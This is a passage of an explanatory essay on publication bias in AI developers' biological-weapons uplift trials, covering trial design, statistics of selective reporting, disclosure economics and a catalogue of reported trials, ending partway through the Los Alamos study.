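# Publication bias and selective reporting in developer-run AI uplift evaluations

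## What is a developer-run uplift trial, and how can its reporting be biased?

An uplift trial compares people given an AI model with people who have only other resources, usually the internet, on the same task. Companies that build AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, run these trials to learn whether a model would help someone do serious harm, especially with biological weapons. The results help them decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put on it. The company that built the model also decides how much of the outcome to publish, so outsiders judging how dangerous models have become depend on a record assembled by an interested party. Medicine has had the same problem with drug trials for decades. Medical researchers use the term "publication bias" for the distortion of the public record that arises when a study's result affects whether anyone publishes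 it.

### How a trial runs

The developer first needs participants who resemble the person it worries about. It cannot recruit actual terrorists, so trials use stand-ins, often students. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon in which participants on the biological tasks needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the field. Trials also vary widely in size. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in biology, software, medicine and other fields. The studies the interviewees discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

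Participants are then randomly assigned to work with or without the model. The two groups therefore differ at the outset only by chance, so a large gap in their final scores probably comes from the model. The control group is supposed to use the internet without AI, but this is hard to enforce because search engines now have AI built in and participants can open a chatbot at home. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), an independent trial of 153 novices, reports such problems in full. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out changed no conclusion. The team also analysed the results with and without the 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

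The other group gets the model, usually with internet access as well. A developer that wants to know the most the model could do removes the safeguards that normally make it refuse dangerous requests, since a determined user might get around them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, reports advice from people who had run uplift studies. Many had seen participants use the model less than the researchers expected, and most favored training participants or choosing people who already knew the tools.

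Everyone works on the same task, which may be a written exercise or laboratory work with a harmless substitute. Experts grade the results against a rubric, a written scheme for awarding points, without knowing which group each answer came from. In the Amazon trial, the experts rated accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated the chance of success as a percentage. The developer then compares the groups' average scores. Participants, however, know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and Paskov and colleagues point out that some of the measured effect may come from what people expect of AI.

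### Ratio and difference

Suppose the control group averages 10 points out of 100 and the group with the model averages 20. The uplift ratio, which is the model group's average divided by the control group's, is 2, and the difference in scores is 10 points. A developer could truthfully write that the model doubled novices' scores, which sounds alarming. It could also truthfully avoid alarming readers by writing that the model added 10 points on a 100-point scale and left novices far short of a good answer.

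The ratio also depends heavily on how well the control group does. If the control group averages 50 out of 100, no model can produce a ratio above 2.

The same problem arises in medicine with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a heart attack. In a statin trial described in *Clinical trial methods for family medicine and primary care*, 7.9% of the control group and 5.5% of the treated group had a coronary event within five years, a reduction of 30% in relative terms and 2.4 percentage points in absolute terms. When the outcome is rare, a relative figure alone can lead readers to overestimate the effect, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*. An uplift ratio can mislead in much the same way when the control group's average is low. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which sets out medicine's main reporting guideline, calls for both relative and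 absolute figures for yes-or-no outcomes, along with each group's result and a measure of precision.

### What a small trial can show

Precision matters because scores vary a lot from person to person, and a small group may do well just because it happens to include two talented people. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error in an estimate. If each group in the invented trial has 12 people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points (they typically lie about 15 points from their group's average), the standard error of the difference between the group averages is 15 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 6 points.

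A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about −2 to 22 points. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers computed such intervals repeatedly in valid trials, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect; any single interval either contains it or doesn't. People tend to forget that "valid" also requires that nobody chose which analysis to present based on the results.

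Because the interval includes zero, the invented trial found no statistically significant uplift, which is called a null result. But the interval also includes an uplift of 22 points, which would more than triple novices' scores from the control average of 10. Greenland and colleagues write that in small studies, even large effects may be "drowned in noise". With 48 people in each group, the standard error would halve, the interval would run from about 4 to 16, and the same 10-point difference would be significant.

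A null result can still be good evidence that a model gives little help, if the trial was precise enough. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) explains how researchers can test this by deciding in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then checking whether the confidence interval (Halsey uses 90%) excludes it. If a 15-point effect would matter, the trial of 24 people has not ruled it out. Readers can make this check only if the developer publishes the interval or enough numbers to compute it.

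Researchers often treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* estimates that about 81% of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant effect may have done this. It has happened with uplift trials too. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive, but a post about it on the forum LessWrong was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*.

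Several nonsignificant results can together be evidence of an effect. The P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model made no difference and every other assumption held. By convention, a result is significant when P is 0.05 or less. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies, each with P = 0.10. None is significant alone, but combined they give P = 0.01, which readers could not calculate if three of the five were missing.

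### From the trial to the system card

Developers report most of these tests in a system card, which some companies call a model card. They publish it with a model to describe the model's capability and safety tests. Much of its purpose is to show where the model stands against a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own safety policy calls for stronger safeguards.

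Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon all have policies of this kind. Gupta and colleagues find that these policies have broadly similar requirements, including that the uplift to non-experts be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Small trials seldom reach statistical significance, so a developer that recruits fewer people is less likely to find that its model has crossed the threshold.

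The developer writes the model card and chooses what goes into it. McCaslin and colleagues quote promises that two companies made in 2025. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each risk category it tracks, and any other context that was decisive for the decision to deploy. Anthropic promised to release key information, without sensitive details. Each company judges for itself what is "key" or "decisive". Paskov and colleagues note that New York and California have passed laws requiring public reporting of safety evaluations, but one of their interviewees still found it hard to learn from model cards whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a long planning exercise.

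Withholding some details of a weapons-related trial is reasonable because they could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show these details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the card. A developer can also disclose much less by giving only a threshold judgment, which states whether the model crossed the threshold but omits the measured effect.

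### How the reporting can go wrong

Bias can enter at several points between the last graded answer and the published card.

- The developer never publishes the trial. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not headed for publication, for proprietary or security reasons; that becomes publication bias only if the results influenced the decision.
- It publishes late. American multi-centre HIV trials took 4.3 years from first enrolment to appear if their results were significant and 6.5 years if they were negative, according to Sterne, Egger and colleagues (2017), in *Addressing reporting biases*, and with AI models a lag of a few months can be enough to put the result after the release.
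- It publishes without numbers, writing only that there was "no significant uplift". Page, Sterne and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses*, call such results incompletely reported, because nobody can combine them with other trials.
- It reports some measures or analyses and drops others because of how they came out, which is outcome reporting bias. A rubric with many items leaves plenty of room for this: with ten independent measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches significance is about 40%.
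- Someone regrades the answers, or changes the weights in the rubric, after seeing the group averages. The new rubric may well be better, but the people who chose it knew which group it would favour.
- The wording misleads. Medical researchers call this spin, and one form of it listed in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* is to treat a non-significant result as if it ruled out an adverse event.

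Outcome reporting bias is common even where editors guard against it. Page and colleagues cite a check of 67 trials in the five leading general medical journals, which found no results for 42% of the outcomes specified in advance. The checkers could count the missing outcomes because they had the trial plans. It is harder to catch a team that measured one outcome in two ways and reported only the better result, because readers see a complete result and no sign of the other. *ROB-ME*, a tool by Page, Sterne and colleagues for judging missing evidence in medical reviews, treats this practice as a separate bias.

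This kind of bias can arise without anyone concealing anything. Sterne and colleagues report that when researchers asked investigators why they had not published, they most often said that the findings were not interesting enough, while others said they had not had time. In 1980, a team testing a heart-rhythm drug on heart attack patients found more deaths among those who took it, attributed this to chance and did not publish at the time. Publishing the result would have helped doctors recognise earlier that this class of drug could kill patients.

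Deliberate concealment also happens. Litigation over the drug Neurontin made internal company emails public, and *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* reproduces some in which the correspondents decided to spin a trial's findings. Without the court case, outsiders would have had only the published articles, from which it is very hard to infer motive.

Unpublished results distort the published average by the same amount whether teams buried them or never got round to writing them up, although the motive matters for blame. Suppose many teams repeat the invented trial of 24 people, and the true uplift is 10 points. Chance scatters their results around 10. The published average is about 6 points if only the null results are published, and about 16 if only the significant ones are. This can happen even when every published trial is faultless.

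## Which results does a developer have reason to withhold?

A drug company has an obvious reason to withhold a disappointing trial, because doctors won't prescribe a drug that doesn't work. An AI developer's incentives are less clear. A model that helps people a lot with a dangerous task is probably a capable one, so a high uplift ratio can bring both scrutiny from regulators and interest from customers.

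### What an alarming result costs

An alarming result first obliges the developer to add safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that in the company's uplift trials the new model had performed significantly better than Google search or older models. The protections included extra AI systems that scan conversations for signs of weapons work, according to Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic tried to keep the protections narrow so that Claude would stay as helpful as its rivals. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan said. Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that the model was dangerous, and it might relax the protections if further testing supported doing so, so a convincing null result would have greatly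 benefited the company.

Delaying a release is also expensive. Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). If a dangerous ability comes to light only after release, the company may have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense" (prospectus, quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*).

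On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to switch both off for every customer to comply. Officials apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the demonstration had found only minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and cooperate on security protocols for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government can reimpose the order if the company falls short. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026)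 adds that the risk of another shutdown could have stood in the way of the share sale. After seeing a disputed jailbreak lead to all this, a developer may well expect worse from publishing a large uplift ratio for biological weapons.

How much an alarming result harms a developer also depends on what the developer has promised to do. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's older safety policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause development. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the new version would stop a release. If Mowshowitz is right, an alarming result now harms Anthropic less under its own rules than it did in 2025, and most of the remaining harm comes from governments and public opinion.

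### What it can earn, and what a null result can cost

Evidence that a model is dangerous can also attract customers. In April 2026, when only selected users had access to Anthropic's Mythos, the White House budget office told cabinet departments that it was preparing for federal agencies to use a version of the model, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon, one of the intended users, was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. The government may just have wanted a capable model, and perhaps would have wanted it as much without any warnings about its dangers.

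A developer can have reasons to withhold a null result, even though publishing it would reassure regulators and support a release with lighter safeguards. Null results can be dull, and dull results tend to go unpublished. *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* (Heesen and Bright, 2025) describes null results as almost entirely absent from the literature in psychology, medicine and other fields. A null result can also be awkward for a company that has spent years warning about AI and biological weapons, because opponents of regulation can cite it and investors may take it as a sign that the model is weaker than they hoped.

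The most convenient result may therefore be a moderate one, high enough to show that the model is powerful but low enough to avoid the stricter safeguards. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, describe a similar model by Alfred Wagenhofer, in which a firm's good news pleases investors but may also provoke another party into harming the firm, for example by entering its market. In some of the model's equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate values. With a regulator in place of the competitor, a developer would publish moderate uplift results and withhold very low and very high ones.

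### Concealment or marketing?

Observers have accused Anthropic both of playing danger down and of playing it up. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had earlier criticized the company over a 2023 promise to define its next danger level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at ASL-3. Claude Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete found no public definition of ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted the last point but noted that the detailed warning-sign tests in the original promise were still missing.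 Neither critic accuses Anthropic of hiding an uplift trial, but the Obsolete case shows that a company can change its rules as its models approach them, and that outsiders may learn of the change late.

Some critics suspect the opposite, that developers use fear to sell their models. The Stack's reporter thought the biological risks reported for Claude Opus 4 looked low on a close reading, and that a cynic might wonder about the marketing value of the warning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing over Mythos (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Others see a political aim. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture (getting rules written in its own favour) through "fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based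 on Fear-Mongering*). A month later, reacting to Anthropic's report of a cyberattack carried out with its models, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that the company was using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The Stack found that criticism of the report was growing.

Anthropic and its allies have answered some of this criticism. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Fortune (2025) reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long rebuttal of what he called inaccurate claims, and that the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm has put money into Anthropic, called it one of the good guys. The prospectus also contains some evidence that warnings are bad for business. According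 to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, Anthropic fears that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in government contracts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), considers the company's cybersecurity concerns credible but says that restricting access may still favour large AI companies.

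Several of these people have interests of their own. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and LeCun has long championed open models. Their complaints are about hacking, lobbying and product launches, so they bear only indirectly on uplift trials. A warning can also be both profitable and true. Fear-based marketing would distort the trial record only if a developer left out or played down results that weakened its warnings. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, would discount almost everything AI companies claim until outsiders can verify it. That seems too strong for a trial whose methods and scores the developer has published in full, but fair for an unsupported statement that a model is dangerous or safe.

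### Respectable reasons for silence

A developer may also withhold a result for reasons unrelated to its image. Publication could reveal hazardous details, although the two group averages reveal far less than participants' answers do. Governments also impose secrecy. Officials had not published the June 2026 order against Anthropic when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, and the company said that even the letter it received gave no details of the security concern. A developer may also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that the company will publish its risk reports with redactions to protect, for example, details of its training methods and the organisations it works with.

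Withholding results for these reasons can still bias the published record. More capable models tend to help participants write more dangerous answers, so the most alarming trials probably need the most redaction. Withholding such a trial entirely is publication bias, even when done in good faith.

### How selection moves the published average

Selective publication distorts uplift ratios as well as differences in scores. Ratios are easiest to handle as logarithms, because a doubling and a halving are then equally far from no effect. Suppose a trial's estimate of the log ratio has a standard error of 0.35 and normally distributed errors. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × 0.35 = 0.686 on either side of the estimate. Since e^0.686 is about 1.99, the interval runs from roughly half the measured ratio to roughly twice it. The invented trial with group averages of 10 and 20 and a standard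 deviation of 15 would need about 23 people in each group to be this precise.

Take a model with a true ratio of 1.3, which is a small but real uplift. A trial finds significant uplift only if it measures a ratio above 1.99. The true log ratio is ln 1.3 = 0.262, so the estimate has to overshoot by 0.686 − 0.262 = 0.424, or 1.21 standard errors. That happens about 11% of the time. The average of the estimates above the cut-off is

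μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

where μ is the true log ratio, σ is the standard error and z is the distance from the truth to the cut-off in standard errors. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area to its left. With these numbers the average is 0.262 + 0.35 × 0.192/0.113 = 0.856, and e^0.856 is about 2.35. If only significant uplift gets published, then, a model that raises novices' scores by 30% appears to more than double them.

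Now take a model with a true ratio of 3.0, made by a developer that publishes only results below 2.8, perhaps because it treats 2.8 as dangerous. Here μ is ln 3 = 1.099 and the cut-off is ln 2.8 = 1.030, which is 0.20 standard errors below the truth. About 42% of trials fall under it. For results below a cut-off the formula becomes μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), which gives 1.099 − 0.35 × 0.391/0.422 = 0.774, or a ratio of about 2.17. (These are averages of the logs, converted back. Ordinary averages of the ratios would be slightly higher, at 2.38 and 2.21.)

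A reader who compared the two published records would conclude that the first model was more dangerous, although the second gives far more help. The problem is worse if developers publish only the results that suit them, say those that are significant but below 2.8. The published average is then about 2.26 when the true ratio is 1.3 and about 2.40 when it is 3.0, so a reader could hardly tell a mild uplift from a tripling.

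Readers can correct for this if they know the selection rule. Heesen and Bright use the same kind of model, in which a normally distributed estimate is published only if it is significant. They show that a scientist who knows about the selection can still converge on the truth by taking it into account when reading each published estimate. They still support measures against publication bias, because the journalists and civil servants who pass results on to everyone else are unlikely to make the correction. Correcting developers' results is harder, since even an expert doesn't know whether high or low results are missing, and the two cases require corrections in opposite directions.

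### What silence reveals

Economists have argued that withholding a result should itself reveal that the result is alarming. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of this argument, called unravelling, in 1981. Suppose that every developer has run a trial, that everyone knows this, and that published results can be checked, so a developer can withhold a result but cannot lie about it. Suppose also that each result has a score from 0 (most alarming) to 1 (most reassuring), that all scores are equally likely, and that each developer wants to look as safe as possible.

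If developers scoring below 0.8 keep quiet, outsiders will assume that a silent developer has the group's average score, 0.4. Those above 0.4 then do better by publishing. The remaining silent developers average 0.2, so those above 0.2 publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain from publishing, and outsiders can infer that score from silence. The process cannot stop earlier, because the average score below any cutoff is lower than the cutoff, so developers just below it do better by publishing.

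The argument fails when outsiders don't know whether a trial took place. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) makes this point to explain why company managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. A manager with bad news can pass for one with no news, because a manager with no news can't prove that. Similarly, a developer whose trial had alarming results can pass for one that never ran a trial.

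Let p be the probability that a trial exists, and let t be the score below which developers withhold. A silent developer may have no trial, which has probability 1 − p, and outsiders then expect the overall average of ½. Or it may have a trial that scored below t, which has probability pt, and outsiders then expect t/2. Weighting the two possibilities gives their estimate after silence:

[(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

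A developer that scores exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so this estimate has to equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

If s is the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is t = (s − s²)/(1 − s²), which simplifies to s/(1 + s). Because every score is equally likely, t is also the share of existing trials that developers withhold. The probability that a developer is silent is (1 − p) + pt, which simplifies to s, and the probability that a silent developer has withheld a trial is 1 − s.

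| Probability that a trial exists (p) | Share of trials withheld | Probability that silence hides a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | none | no silence to explain |

The share of results that developers withhold falls slowly as outsiders become more certain that a trial took place. Even when outsiders are 99% sure, developers can still hide one result in eleven. That figure assumes that all scores are equally likely. With a bell-shaped distribution, developers withhold 39% of results when outsiders are 50% sure and 18% when they are 90% sure. Smith proves more generally that there is a single cut-off for withholding results, which is always below the average score and rises as outsiders become less sure that the information exists. Smith suggests that the model suits drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times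 outsiders can't predict.

The model also assumes that publishing has no downside for the developer, which is doubtful for a weapons-related trial. Suppose everyone knows a trial took place, but publishing it has a downside of size c on the same scale from 0 to 1. In Smith's version of a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia, the developer then withholds scores below 2c if all scores are equally likely. A downside of 0.1, whether from revealing hazardous details or trade secrets, is enough for the developer to withhold the most alarming fifth of results.

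Outsiders don't know how much publishing a result would harm the developer either, and sometimes publishing may help it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, build a model in which only the sender knows the cost or benefit of disclosure. When they fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found evidence that these costs vary a lot from firm to firm. Their sample also contained plenty of bad news, which the classic models predict managers would withhold. An alarming result in a system card is thus weak evidence that the developer publishes everything, because reporting it may have done the developer little harm or even helped it.

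The assumption that developers want to look safe matters most. Silence from a developer that wants to look safe suggests an alarming result, but a developer that uses fear to sell its models has more reason to hide a null result. If some developers would rather look powerful, outsiders can't tell which kind of result silence suggests. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) lists this uncertainty about the sender's aims among the known reasons unravelling fails, along with disclosure costs and doubt about what evidence the sender has.

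Unravelling also requires outsiders to be suspicious enough of silence, and people often aren't. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number and earned more for accuracy, while the first earned more when the guess was high. In theory, everyone with a 2 or more should reveal it. Players revealed a 4 or 5 about 95% of the time, but most of those with a 2 kept quiet, and this earned them more because the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. Play reached the theoretical outcome only in a version where participants switched roles at random and learned the true number after each of the 45 rounds. Readers of system cards seldom find out what a developer left unpublished, so they have little chance to learn this way.

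Finally, the model treats p as fixed, but a developer has some control over it. Jin and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which sellers avoid collecting data on their products so that nobody can later demand it. A developer that expects bad news could likewise decide not to run a trial. It can also run trials without disclosing them. Rappoport proves that a sender who always wants to look better benefits when others think it has less evidence, even if the evidence is of many kinds and the sender can reveal only part of it. A developer that wants to look safe therefore gains from leaving outsiders unsure how many trials it has run, and a trial registry would reduce that uncertainty.

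## Which trials have developers reported, and which are missing?

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, checked seven developers for uplift trials. It credited Anthropic with one and DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI with none. But OpenAI had published a trial in early 2024. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists it as a test of GPT-4 on 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Meta had also reported a trial in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Participants worked in pairs for six hours on fictitious attack plans, using either the internet alone or the internet plus Llama 3, and Meta found no significant uplift.

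The institute's count makes sense only if it was limited to current models. The one trial it included was Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. GPT-4 and Llama 3 were no longer their makers' best models by then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a later edition, grades risk assessment only for each company's current flagship model, and the 2025 edition probably followed the same rule. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) explicitly distinguished current models from earlier ones. They read eight companies' model cards for the research institute Epoch AI and found that only Anthropic claimed to have run written uplift trials on its current models, though other companies had tried them earlier.

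Many of the biological tests that companies report have no human participants. Ho and Berg estimated that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI reported four for its models o3 and o4-mini, in a section that looked much shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing to show whether they had run any. xAI said in a draft policy that it had "examined utilizing" four such tests, but did not make clear whether it had used them.

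By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's index covered nine companies, and the institute found no uplift trial in the system card of any of their flagship models. Such counts can change quickly. In the index's winter 2025 edition, the institute criticized Anthropic for having no trial in its latest round of testing. Anthropic then reported two trials for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7, which was its flagship when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

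### The trials on record

A list that includes older models is longer.

| Developer | Model and task | Reported | Participants | Published result | Preregistered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, written | Early 2024 | 100 | Mild uplift, not significant | Unclear |
| Meta | Llama 3, written | July 2024 | Teams of two | No significant uplift | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, written | May 2025 | 8–10 per group | Much higher scores with Claude | Unclear |
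| Anthropic | A version of Claude, laboratory pilot | September 2025 | 8 | No uplift seen, no scores | No plan mentioned |
| Google DeepMind (run by outsiders) | Several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, laboratory | 2025–26 | Probably 153 | No significant uplift overall | Probably |
| Anthropic | Later Claude models, including Opus 4.6, written | 2025–26 | Mostly PhD-level experts | Higher scores with Claude in at least two trials | Unclear |
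| Los Alamos, with OpenAI | o1, laboratory | December 2025 | 10 | Every participant's result, not significant | No plan mentioned |
| Amazon | Nova 2.0 Lite, written | January 2026 | Nearly 800 | Uplift in one domain, no figures | No plan mentioned |
| Amazon | Unnamed model, written | July 2026 | 527 | Material uplift in one of four domains | Criteria set in advance |
| Reflection | Beam against Kimi K3, written | November 2026 | 20 | 17 scored zero, not significant | Unclear |
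| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba, Mistral | None reported by June 2026 | | | | |

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the system cards of that autumn's models may add to this list.

Google DeepMind's system card for Gemini 3.1 Pro does not mention an uplift trial, but it refers readers to a longer report on Gemini 3 Pro. That report includes preliminary results from a laboratory trial by an outside company, Panoplia Laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and helped pay for it. From the description, it appears to be the preregistered trial of 153 novices that Hong and colleagues published in 2026. It is harder for any one company to withhold a result when outsiders run the trial for several companies.

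Amazon's two entries may describe a single trial. In January 2026 Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, reported that a study with nearly 800 participants had found the model below Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also mentioned a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, for which Amazon had added safeguards, but they gave no effect sizes. Six months later Gupta and colleagues published detailed results for an unnamed model. The two papers share five authors and an outside contractor, and both found their main uplift in the radiological domain. The participant numbers differ, but the later paper counts only those whose work was usable. (It gives the total as 527, although the group sizes it lists add up to 531.)

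If this was one trial, the results look less reassuring than the January verdict. Gupta and colleagues called an uplift material if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both when participants wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. The radiological results met these and all the paper's other criteria, so by the paper's rule the model provided uplift. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and the results of a retest no longer exceeded the criteria. The January verdict may describe the model after some of these changes, but Krishna and colleagues do not say so.

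Gupta and colleagues also stress that they set their criteria before collecting data. Setting criteria first is good practice, but a company's statement that it did so is weaker evidence than a dated public plan.

The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices using its new model, Beam, with novices using Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. This comparison tests whether releasing Beam would add to the existing danger, but without an internet-only group it cannot measure the uplift from either model. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but a trial of 20 people is too small to show that. When one person in ten scores above zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Reflection did publish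 the counts, so readers can check its conclusion.

### Anthropic's eight-person pilot

In 2024 Anthropic ran a trial in a real laboratory in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic described the trial in a single paragraph of *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, published in September 2025, at least eight months after the trial ended. It is unclear whether the company had mentioned the trial in public before. Anthropic reported that it saw no evidence of uplift, but it gave no scores and did not say how many people were in each group.

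A trial with eight people could hardly have found a statistically significant difference. Suppose four people had Claude and four did not. If all four with Claude had succeeded and the other four had failed, P would be 2/70, or about 0.03, because only 2 of the 70 ways to choose which four of the eight succeed split the groups perfectly. If one person without Claude had also succeeded, P would rise to 0.14. In the actual trial, Anthropic writes, all participants, including those without Claude, did surprisingly well on every task, which left Claude little room to help.

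Anthropic reasonably concluded that the pilot "did not provide strong evidence one way or another about AI uplift". But it also suggested that tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by working in a laboratory, may be less of an obstacle than many experts believe. That would make AI more worrying, and the suggestion relied on the same small sample of eight people doing basic procedures. Anthropic hedged the suggestion and used the pilot mainly to argue for a larger study, which it was helping to fund.

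This is hard to call concealment, because Anthropic could have left the pilot out without anyone noticing. The post argues that people should take biological risk from AI seriously, and the pilot's null result does not help that argument. The delay in reporting it is more of a problem, because for at least part of 2025 anyone combining the evidence on laboratory uplift may have been missing a trial without knowing it.

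### The Los Alamos study

In July 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They planned to test in a working laboratory how much GPT-4o, including its vision and voice features, helped experts and novices with standard procedures. In December 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The paper does not mention the announcement, but the trial almost certainly came out of the partnership.

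The clearest evidence is Los Alamos National Laboratory's July newsletter item, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), which describes the same task with non-experts as a product of a year's work with OpenAI. The people match as well. Nick Generous, who spoke for the laboratory in 2024, co-wrote the paper. The paper also thanks Tejal Patwardhan of OpenAI, whom Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) identified as a technical lead on the company's preparedness team. OpenAI supplied the models, and Los Alamos paid for the research.

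Participants had to genetically modify harmless bacteria to make a protein, which took about three days. Five people had only the internet, and five had both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Anyone who failed could try again, and staff helped people who got stuck. The size of the uplift depends heavily on what counts as success.

| Measure of success | Internet only | With o1 | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
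| Completed every stage at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Completed every stage within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

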